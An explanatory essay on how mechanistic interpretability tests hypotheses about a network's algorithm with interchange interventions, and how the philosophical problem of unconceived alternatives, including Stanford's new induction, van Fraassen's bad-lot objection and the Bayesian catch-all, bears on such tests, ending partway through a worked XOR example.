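# Unconceived alternatives in mechanistic interpretability: what tested explanations of neural networks may leave out

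## How do researchers test a hypothesis about a network's algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A neural network takes in numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and combines the numbers from the layer before, until the last layer produces an answer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers, which are called weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers therefore study the trained network, propose a short procedure that a person can follow, and run experiments to test whether the network computes its answers that way.

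The experiments can be strict, but they compare only the procedures that somebody has written down. A procedure can pass every experiment even if there is a better explanation that nobody has proposed. Philosophers of science use the term "unconceived alternative" for an explanation that fits the available evidence at least as well as the accepted one but that nobody has thought of yet. How many such alternatives could exist depends on what the experiments can rule out.

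### Reading and overwriting a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher can record any activation on any input, overwrite it with another number, and let the rest of the computation continue. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with the study of weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and manipulate the small parts exactly. In one sense, they add, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network because they can read all its weights, but a list of several billion weights isn't an explanation anyone can use.

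So the researcher looks for a smaller description, a proposed procedure called a high-level algorithm. The researcher treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm has only a handful of variables with meaningful names. The network is said to implement the algorithm if the two respond alike when an experimenter changes corresponding variables.

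*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, each from 0 to 9. If the network always gets the sum right, its answers don't show how it computes the sum, because adding the numbers in any order gives the same result. One hypothesis, H1, is that the network first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. An obvious rival, H2, is that it first computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a*.

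### Features, circuits and alignment maps

To test H1, a researcher needs a guess about where the network represents the sum *a* + *b*. The simplest guess is a single neuron, but this is usually a bad guess because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Most work therefore looks for features (properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents) as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. There is no settled definition of a feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines one fairly strictly, as a variable in a causal model. The feature's input side is how its value depends on the input, and its output side is how its value changes the answer. For *a* + *b*, the input side is that the value is 9 when the first two numbers are 4 and 5, and the output side is that the network adds *c* to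 it.

Researchers do not always have a feature in mind before they look. The most popular tool for that case is the sparse autoencoder. It rests on the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network of two layers, which its makers train on the activations of the network under study. The first layer turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of strengths $f_1, \dots, f_m$, nearly all of them zero. The second layer multiplies each strength by a learned direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, so that

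$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m .$$

Training rewards the autoencoder for closely matching the network's activations with few non-zero strengths. Someone then labels each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The list of entries is a proposal about what the features are, and it depends on the text used in training. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had one.

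A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means removing some components and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) work with very small networks, where they delete every neuron and connection outside the candidate circuit and run what remains. They define the circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit disagrees with the full network. In the adding network, ablation could show that the answer depends on a certain group of neurons. It is much less useful for finding out what those neurons represent, because an activation of zero need not stand for the number zero or for anything else the network normally computes.

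To do that, the researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that matches each variable of the high-level algorithm to the internal activations that stand for it. For H1, the map might match the variable *a* + *b* to a group of neurons in a middle layer.

### Interchange interventions

After choosing a site, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 9). She records the activation at the site during the source run. Then she runs the base input again, replaces the activation at the site with the recorded one, and reads the network's answer. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching in many papers. Because a real input produced the recorded activation, it has a definite meaning under the hypothesis, unlike a zero or an arbitrary number.

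If the site holds *a* + *b*, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network would then add the base input's *c* and answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the site holds *b* + *c*, the swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 9, and the network would add the base input's *a* and answer 14 + 1 = 15. The network answers 12, so H1 passes and H2 fails.

The choice of source input determines whether the test can distinguish H1 from H2. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) in their illustration, and H1 gives 12 there too, but so does H2, since 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. For a source input $(a', b', c')$, H1 gives $a' + b' + c$ and H2 gives $a + b' + c'$, and these are equal whenever $a' - a = c' - c$. A researcher who had never thought of H2 would have no reason to avoid such sources, or to notice that she had picked one.

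One swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that comes out as the hypothesis predicts. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). For a set $D$ of pairs of a base input $x$ and a source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[ N_{s \to x} = A_{s \to x} \right],$$

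where $N_{s \to x}$ is the network's answer after the swap, $A_{s \to x}$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose the network really follows H1, and the pairs come at random from all inputs. H1 then has an IIA of 1. H2 has an IIA of 0.067, because the condition $a' - a = c' - c$ holds for 670 of the 10,000 ways to choose the four digits.

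A hypothesized algorithm may describe a real network only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They then tested at each layer whether some part of the activations held one number alone, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. They could locate each number separately through layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first did better than the other two orders, probably because the network processes text from left to right, so its activations at the second number cannot depend on the third. But even this hypothesis was only partly accurate, and they concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs.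 They ask whether an IIA of 0.7 would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading account that often happens to match.

One hypothesis in their experiment, that part of the activations carries the final answer, had a perfect IIA of 1 at every layer. But this hypothesis is trivially accurate and doesn't explain how the network reaches the answer. A high IIA supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis describes the steps between the input and the answer.

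The score also depends on both the algorithm and the alignment map, so a low score may be due to the map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case in which two neurons each carry a mixture of two input values. The correct algorithm fails the test when neurons are swapped one at a time, but passes when the activations are rotated by 20 degrees before the swap and rotated back afterward. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to learn a rotation under which the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The paper tests it on a network that determines whether two pairs of objects match in the same way (the objects are equal in both pairs, or unequal in both). For the natural algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair first, the best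 IIA was 0.60 from a search over groups of neurons and 1.00 from a learned rotation.

If the alignment map can be any invertible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues show that even linear maps can link two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

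### A hypothesis that nobody listed

The tests favored H1 over H2 in the adding network, but even if the alignment map is sensible and the network's output matches H1's prediction on every further pair of inputs, a third hypothesis, H3, fits the results equally well. According to H3, the site holds *a* and *b* separately, and a later layer adds all three numbers. Swapping the whole site replaces 1 and 2 with 4 and 5, so the later layer computes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. H1 predicts the same output, both here and for every other base and source. A researcher could run all million pairs of the thousand possible inputs without finding a difference between the two hypotheses.

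Researchers could find it by swapping a smaller part of the site. Under H3, some part carries *a* alone, and overwriting only that part gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

| Swap on base input (1, 2, 3) | H1: *a* + *b* first | H2: *b* + *c* first | H3: *a* and *b* kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, source (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Whole site, source (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Only the part carrying *a*, source (4, 5, 9) | no such part | no such part | 9 |

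A network that follows H1 could not match this result on every input. If the site holds only the sum, it is in the same state for a second base input, (2, 1, 3), as for (1, 2, 3), so any partial swap from the same source must give the same answer for both. Under H3 the answers are 8 and 9. The experiment is therefore decisive, and it is not especially hard to run. But researchers who assume H1 have no reason to try it, because under H1 the site holds a single quantity with no parts to swap separately. The difference between the hypotheses is substantive, since later layers can read *a* by itself from this site only under H3.

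Geiger and colleagues found something close to H3 in their work on distributed alignment search. They studied BERT, a language model, after it had been trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word (such as "taxi" and "car"). The task was to classify whether the first sentence makes the second true. The proposed algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, and its IIA was 1.00 with the best alignment. The researchers then learned a second rotation to test whether the representation of this variable could be split into two parts, one for each word's identity. It could be split almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the same test gave about 0.5, no better than chance, so that network does seem to store the relation. The researchers found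 this difference because they had thought of the alternative explanation and tested for it.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Researchers arrive at an explanation by two main routes, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". On the first route, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts do. On the second, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then searches the network for a place that might be running it, as in the adding example.

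On the circuit-first route, software now does much of the work of finding circuits, and people still do most of the interpreting, though that is starting to change. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 84 small networks whose algorithms were known in advance. For each component of a circuit, the agent looks at the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening. The best agents assigned the right type of role to 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, one agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. But an agent proposes another role only if a test refutes the first, and otherwise moves on to the next component. An agent that proposed H1 first and tested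 it by swapping the whole site would therefore never consider H3.

The algorithm-first route depends on which candidate algorithms researchers write down, and Méloux and colleagues found no systematic method for choosing them. Earlier work had proposed a few by hand. A year later, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) described much the same practice in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* and pointed out its limit. People can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they have mastered addition, but nobody has the same mastery of predicting how proteins fold, a task that some networks perform.

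### Hypothesis spaces

An investigation's hypothesis space is the set of candidate explanations that the researchers can consider. Sometimes this space is a list, such as H1 and H2 or the seven small algorithms that Pîslar and colleagues tested on GPT-2, and researchers don't test explanations that aren't on it.

In other cases, the researcher defines the space of hypotheses with a description language. The language consists of some basic operations and rules for combining them, and every combination counts as a hypothesis, even if nobody has ever written it out. Méloux and colleagues used both approaches on a network that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They first tested two algorithms picked by hand, then enumerated every formula built from AND, OR and negation to a depth of three and found 56 that compute the function. Without a limit on depth, such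 a space is usually infinite. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) compares a space of this kind to Borges's Library of Babel, with the basic operations as the letters and each hypothesis as a book.

A language can cover many more algorithms than a list, but only those that its operations can express. Suppose the language for the adding network is "add two of the numbers, then add the third". It contains three algorithms, including H1 and H2, but a complete search of it would miss H3, because the language cannot describe a site that only stores two numbers. If each step can instead either copy a number or add two numbers, the language includes H3. But it also includes infinitely many other algorithms, since, as Pîslar and colleagues remark, one can always pad an algorithm with useless steps. H3 might therefore still remain unexamined.

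Saulus and colleagues propose learning the algorithm from the network's activations, so that an expert doesn't have to guess it, but researchers must still choose what kinds of algorithm the method can express. The method assumes that a small number of hidden factors carry all the influence of some activations on others, and that each factor has a few activations tied to it alone. Under these assumptions, it can recover the factors up to a relabelling. It cannot propose an algorithm that violates these assumptions.

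## What is the problem of unconceived alternatives?

A researcher who accepts H1 because H2 failed its test is making what philosophers of science call an eliminative inference. She lists the competing explanations, refutes all but one (or shows that the others are improbable), and accepts the one that remains. People often reason this way, and it mostly works. But *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) gives the example of someone who knows nothing about computers and tries to find out by elimination why one has stopped working. That person could rule out every cause they can name without getting any closer to the real one.

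Elimination is logically valid. If one of A, B and C is true, and B and C are false, then A is true. But experiments that refute B and C don't show that one of the three is true. If anything, refuting B and C makes it less likely that the list included the truth.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford traces this worry to John Stuart Mill and Pierre Duhem in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mill observed that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts, and he thought there were probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where one of two contradictory theorems must be true. Refuting the hypothesis that light is a swarm of projectiles does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else. Physicists have since adopted a quantum-mechanical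 account of light that matches neither hypothesis.

Mill and Duhem showed that there could always be another hypothesis, and Stanford argued from the historical record in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that there usually is one.

### Stanford's new induction

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* breaks the argument into four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. In some domain of science, researchers have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a serious alternative to it.
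2. So researchers are probably not good at thinking of all the serious alternatives in that domain.
3. Elimination is reliable only if researchers can think of all the serious alternatives.
4. So elimination is probably not reliable in that domain.

The evidence for the opening premise is a list of theories that scientists accepted before anyone had thought of the theories that later replaced them. For example, Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry replaced phlogiston chemistry, and germ theory eventually replaced the miasma theory of disease. Stanford claims that the evidence available at the time already supported the successor about as well as the accepted theory. He calls the inference from the failures of past scientists to the limits of present ones the "new induction" over the history of science.

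Stanford applies the argument only to theories that scientists support by eliminating rivals, in domains where things are too small, too slow or too distant to observe easily. The argument weakens as things get closer to ordinary perception, so it is weaker for amoebas than for quarks. He also excludes far-fetched possibilities such as an all-powerful deceiver. Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that an unconceived alternative must also be a serious scientific competitor to the existing theories. If such alternatives are likely to exist, Stanford concludes, scientists should use their fundamental theories as tools without believing them to be even approximately true. This conflicts with scientific realism, the view that the best theories are at least approximately true, including what they state about things nobody can observe.

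Stanford's detailed cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He chose biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. One case is pangenesis, the theory Charles Darwin published in 1868, which Stanford also discusses in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). According to Darwin, every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells, which carry them to the offspring, where they direct its growth. *Presume It Not*, by Novick and Scholl, lists what the theory could explain. In Darwin's account, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules. Traits a parent acquires during life can pass to the child because the gemmules come from the whole body. Some animals regrow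 lost limbs because gemmules gather at the wound, and an ancestor's trait can reappear after several generations because gemmules can lie dormant.

Pangenesis assumes that the parent's body produces the features of the child's body through gemmules. Darwin missed the possibility of a common cause. The same hereditary material could shape both a father's nose and his daughter's, so his need not affect hers. Modern genetics is a common-cause theory, and such a theory could explain the facts Darwin had as well as pangenesis could. Darwin was nevertheless privately very confident in pangenesis. He wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn, it would one day reappear "begotten by some other father".

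Stanford finds similar gaps in the work of Darwin's successors. Francis Galton did propose a common-cause theory, but he did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others present. August Weismann did not conceive of how specialized cells, such as muscle or skin cells, could each contain a full copy of the organism's hereditary information.

### Older arguments against realism

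The new induction resembles the older pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful past theories turned out to be false. Larry Laudan's well-known 1981 list of such theories includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the caloric theory of heat and the optical ether. A realist can answer that today's theories are much more successful than those were. This answer works less well against Stanford, because his induction is about the people who devise theories. As Novick and Scholl put it, current theorists are as limited as past ones, even if their theories may be better.

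Because Stanford's argument is about theorists rather than theories, he cannot use some of the most striking historical evidence against realism, as Frost-Arnold points out in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*. If scientists had already thought of the successor theory and rejected it, the case is a failure of judgement rather than of imagination. And if they never accepted the old theory by elimination, its later rejection is not evidence about how reliable elimination is.

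Stanford also rejects an older argument that the evidence fails to settle which theory is true, which relied on recipes for turning any theory into a rival with exactly the same observable consequences. One recipe, from Andre Kukla, takes a theory T and produces the claim that T's observable consequences are all true but T itself is false. Stanford replies that this repeats Descartes's evil demon argument, and casts no more doubt on physics than on the existence of tables. Other recipes add a detail to a particular theory that doesn't affect its predictions. Newton's mechanics, for instance, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at constant speed, so each choice of speed gives a different "rival". A sensible Newtonian can drop any claim about the speed, and even a wrong claim about it would leave nearly everything else in the theory correct.

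Some realists think the failure of these recipes settles the matter. Philip Kitcher responded "give us a rival explanation", and said realists would then consider whether it is a serious threat. Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that rivals matter even if later evidence could separate them, provided that the present evidence doesn't and that the same predicament returns each time scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory. He calls this "recurrent, transient" underdetermination. In the adding network, an algorithm padded with useless steps is an artificial rival. H3 is the kind that concerns Stanford, because one more swap would distinguish it from H1 if anybody thought of doing it.

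### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen made an earlier objection that, unlike Stanford's argument, does not need a historical premise. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), he criticizes inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than any available competitor. He points out that the rule lets us choose only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot".

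He distinguishes comparing hypotheses from believing one of them. Evidence can show that one proposed hypothesis is better than the rest. But believing it means thinking it more likely true than false, which requires already thinking that the truth is more likely than not to be among the proposed hypotheses. Comparing them with each other gives no reason to think so.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén illustrates the problem with an example. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and her cheese disappears. She can think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but she would be foolish to believe it because she has not considered that a mouse might have taken the cheese.

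Van Fraassen considers several replies to this problem. One is that humans have a natural gift for finding the right hypotheses. He answers that evolution selects for what helped organisms survive in the past, which is no reason to expect our new theories to be true. Another is that scientists have to choose some theory to get on with their work. But a forced choice reveals little about what someone believes. For example, a walker who will die of exposure if she stays where she is may sensibly jump a crevasse, even if she thinks she will probably fall.

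Van Fraassen also argues that the best available explanation is probably false. It belongs to a large class of equally good explanations, most of them never formulated and most of them false, and we know of nothing else that would set it apart. This argument is much more ambitious than his original objection, which does not depend on it, and he admits that he thinks something is wrong with it. The realist Stathis Psillos challenged him to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the range of proposed hypotheses. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, reply that van Fraassen need only ask for a reason to believe that it lies inside.

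Background knowledge might be such a reason. Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of inference to the best explanation, argued that the objection undermines itself. Its proponents accept that scientists can rank theories reliably, but Lipton held that scientists could do this only if their background theories were mostly true. Those theories were once new hypotheses that scientists had to think of, so scientists must be fairly good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén finds "reliably" ambiguous. Scientists can reliably rank theories by how well the evidence supports them, even when their background theories are false. But they often can't reliably rank theories by how close they are to the truth, because the evidence can mislead them. For decades the available evidence favored fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory that they drift, and it came to favor drift only in the 1950s or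 1960s.

Lipton's argument therefore does not show that bad lots are unlikely in general. A more modest claim is plausible, that background knowledge makes a bad lot unlikely when people have plenty of experience with the kind of cause involved. Almost everyone who hears scratching in a wall thinks of a mouse, for example, because they know a lot about houses and mice. Background knowledge helps much less in the remote domains that Stanford discusses.

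Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, defends the rule differently, arguing that any form of inference can lead to a false conclusion if its inputs are bad, and that nobody blames the rules of deductive logic for this. Dellsén answers that the hypotheses in a bad lot are not premises. The premises in the cheese example are that the cheese is missing and that the prank is the best of the three explanations she has considered. Both are true, yet the conclusion is improbable, whereas a valid deduction from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion.

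Dellsén concludes that the rule needs changing. Alan Musgrave had suggested that the best explanation must also be good enough, but nobody has worked out what "good enough" requires. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, proposes that one may apply the rule only with certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means fairly late in an inquiry. This would rule out the inference to a prank. But the problem recurs, because the condition covers only easily available explanations, and in a remote domain the true one may not be among them. Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion, so that one adopts the best available explanation only as a working hypothesis for further research. This version avoids the objection, since nobody can investigate a hypothesis they haven't thought of, but it gives no reason to believe the explanation.

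### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian reasoning shows how much an incomplete list of hypotheses can matter. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is how likely it is before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. To get the posterior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis is after the evidence, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the sum of these products for all hypotheses. That sum must cover every possibility, including those that nobody has formulated.

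Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an exchange about this between the statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage. Barnard said that nobody can list all the possible hypotheses, and that without a complete list there is no total to divide by. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else", which is the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The philosophers Abner Shimony and John Earman are among those who have examined this device.

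Adding it makes the list complete, but it is hard to say how probable "something else" makes a given observation. Suppose H1 and H2 each have a prior of 0.35 and the catch-all has the remaining 0.3. The evidence has probability 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.1 if H2 is true. Call its unknown probability under the catch-all *L*. Then

$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.9}{0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.1 + 0.3L} = \frac{0.315}{0.35 + 0.3L}.$$

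| Assumed value of *L* | Posterior of H1 | Posterior of H2 | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

H1 is nine times as probable as H2 in every row, so a researcher can compare them without knowing *L*. But she needs *L* to say how probable H1 is, and if *L* exceeds about 0.93, H1 is more likely false than true. These figures illustrate van Fraassen's distinction between comparing hypotheses and believing one. Leaving the catch-all out of the calculation is equivalent to setting *L* to zero, which assumes that no unformulated hypothesis could have produced the evidence.

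Nobody can compute *L*, because it is a probability-weighted average over all the unformulated hypotheses, and nobody knows what they are or how probable each one is. In the adding network, H3 predicts the same results as H1 for every swap of the whole site. If hypotheses like H3 made up most of the catch-all, *L* would be close to H1's likelihood, as in the bottom row.

The same arithmetic applies when an experiment refutes a hypothesis. With the same priors, suppose the evidence is impossible under H2 and certain under both H1 and the catch-all. The probability of H1 rises from 0.35 to 0.54 and that of the catch-all from 0.30 to 0.46, so the chance that the truth is on the list falls from 0.70 to 0.54.

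One response is that the catch-all deserves only a small prior. Ruhmkorff reports that Earman thought a careful survey of the possibilities could justify this, and that Stanford criticizes both Earman and Shimony for supposing that assumptions can limit the number of serious alternatives. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.05 and the rest is split equally, the posterior of H1 stays between 0.81 and 0.90 whatever *L* is.

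However, a small prior doesn't always make the catch-all safe to ignore. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine the shortcut of estimating how probable the evidence would be if a theory were false by looking only at the theory's most probable rivals. Suppose a theory has a prior of 0.5 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.01. Its known rivals have a combined prior of 0.49 and give the evidence a probability of 0.0001. If we ignore the catch-all, which has the remaining prior of 0.01, the theory's posterior is 0.99. But if the evidence is certain under the catch-all, the theory's posterior is 0.33. The shortcut fails here because the evidence is improbable under every known theory, whereas ignoring a small catch-all causes little error when at least one known theory predicts the evidence well.

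Researchers sometimes formulate a hypothesis that was previously part of the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of a patient's symptoms. The symptoms may already be on record, so the probabilities can change without any new observation. In the example with H1 and H2, suppose a researcher had set *L* to zero without saying so and put H1 at 0.90. A colleague then formulates a hypothesis that should get 0.2 of the catch-all's 0.3 prior probability and that predicts the old evidence as well as H1 does. Even if *L* is still zero for the rest of the catch-all, H1 drops to 0.59.

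### Does the historical record support the induction?

Ruhmkorff accepts that individual scientists often fail to think of serious alternatives, but denies that this shows how many are left to find. People may be bad at noticing tigers, he remarks, even if there aren't always tigers around. Stanford's cases are also all theories that scientists later replaced with new ones, so each was bound to have a missed alternative, namely its replacement. Theories that scientists still accept can't be counted on either side, because nobody can tell whether they have unconceived rivals.

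The same record would appear if each domain had only a few plausible theories. Suppose a domain had six, and scientists had tried and discarded five. A historian would see an unbroken series of failures of imagination, but the sixth theory would be in a very strong position. Ruhmkorff's criticism convincingly shows that Stanford has not established a high prior for the catch-all, but it doesn't justify a low one. Ruhmkorff says that realists still need to give a reason to think that serious unconceived alternatives are unlikely.

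In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi tries to turn the induction against its defenders. Philosophers have repeatedly failed to foresee serious objections to their theories. For example, Plato's theory of Forms faced the "third man" argument, and behaviorism faced Noam Chomsky's criticisms of its account of language learning. If past failures of imagination are a reason not to believe current scientific theories, they are equally a reason not to believe current philosophical theories, including the theory that we should not believe current science.

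Mizrahi's argument may be a problem for a committed antirealist, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to rely on elimination. It casts doubt on the conclusion that elimination is unreliable without providing evidence that elimination is reliable. A reader who accepts the whole argument could consistently suspend judgement about both the scientific theory and the philosophy.

Another objection is that nobody has defined the "relevant" or "serious" alternatives that scientists are supposed to have missed. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers three definitions. If an alternative is relevant when it has a real chance of being true, then most of the theories on Stanford's list do not qualify, because theories such as phlogiston and miasma never had one. That leaves a single missed alternative in each domain, the current theory. The result is the same if today's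 scientists judge which alternatives were relevant. If the scientists of the time are the judges, one has to show that they would have found the later theory plausible, and it is far from obvious that eighteenth-century physicists would have found the quantum theory of light plausible. Votsis (2008) similarly objects that Stanford's requirements for a genuine rival are too weak, because a theory could meet them without any evidence.

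The complaint weakens Stanford's long list of examples more than it weakens his detailed cases. Galton worked out a common-cause theory of heredity in Darwin's lifetime, so scientists of that period could formulate such a theory and take it seriously. But this also suggests that the failure was Darwin's rather than the scientific community's.

### Believing only part of a theory

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists regularly fail to conceive of later theories, but calls the problem a red herring. Realists already had to explain how they could believe current science when so many past theories were false. They usually answered that they believe only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive, and Chakravartty argues that the same answer works here. Chakravartty proposes identifying these parts in advance by looking for properties that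 scientists understand well enough to manipulate in highly systematic ways. Physicists have changed their minds about much of what an electron is, but they still hold that it has negative charge, a property they can manipulate in many ways. Nobody could manipulate Darwin's gemmules, so a careful realist would not have been especially committed to them.

Magnus (2009) disagrees that the problem is a red herring, because the problem explains why science falls short when it does, whereas the pessimistic induction only shows that it has. Chakravartty's reply makes the problem less serious, but it can remove the very part of an explanation that people wanted. In the adding network, even the most systematic swaps of the whole site justify believing only that the site carries the contribution of *a* and *b* to the answer, not that it holds their sum.

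Novick and Scholl think that biologists have long guarded against the problem. Darwin's contemporaries did not share his confidence in pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped many facts together better than any earlier attempt, but complained that all its elements were inferences and none proven. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made much the same criticism. Both wanted evidence for gemmules that did not depend on how much they would explain. Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal, which requires independent evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. They argue that twentieth-century genetics increasingly met the standard, as experiments traced heredity first to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

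This is a good reason to trust genetics more than pangenesis. But a cause can exist and be able to produce an effect without having produced it in a particular case. Novick and Scholl allow researchers to use explanatory reasoning to decide whether it did, and researchers can still get this last step wrong if the actual cause is one that nobody has considered.

### Does modern science search better?

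Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber object that Stanford's evidence mostly concerns three individuals over about 25 years, when the scientific community was small. A larger community with more time may find what any one person misses, and biologists did find the missing theories of heredity fairly soon in historical terms. Stanford has answered that the range of serious possibilities may have no clear limit, in which case no finite search would exhaust it. He has also argued that modern scientific institutions discourage unorthodox theories.

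Neither side can settle this for science as a whole. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, makes the question more tractable by asking when the absence of known rivals is evidence that there are none. The answer depends on social and historical facts, such as how the scientific community is organized and how much time has passed. (The no-alternatives argument goes a step further and treats a fruitless search as evidence for the theory itself.)

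In the example with H1 and H2, suppose that researchers would have had an 80% chance of finding the truth by now if it lay in the catch-all. Their failure to find it lowers the catch-all's prior from 0.30 to 0.08. Even if *L* is 0.9, the posterior of H1 is 0.78 rather than 0.51. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, the posterior of H1 rises only to 0.53. So the lack of a rival can add a good deal of support to a theory that thousands of people have tried to replace for a century, but it adds almost none to one that a single group proposed last year.

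## How many different explanations can pass the same causal tests?

If the search was short, failing to find a rival explanation is only weak evidence that none exists. For a very small network, a computer can try every candidate that a description language allows, so the search isn't limited to explanations that people have thought of. Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of search on networks that compute simple logical functions and found tens of thousands of explanations that passed the causal tests.

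### Every explanation of a small network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and answer yes when the first is true and the second is not. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer yes when either is true. Both methods always give the same answers, so a mechanistic explanation has to specify which intermediate steps the network computes and which neurons compute them.

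For the circuit-first approach, the researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. A reading is valid if each neuron's gate follows consistently from the gates assigned to the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

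Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of its two inputs. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as "on".

| Inputs A, B | Activation | Gate value with cut-off 0.5 | Gate value with cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

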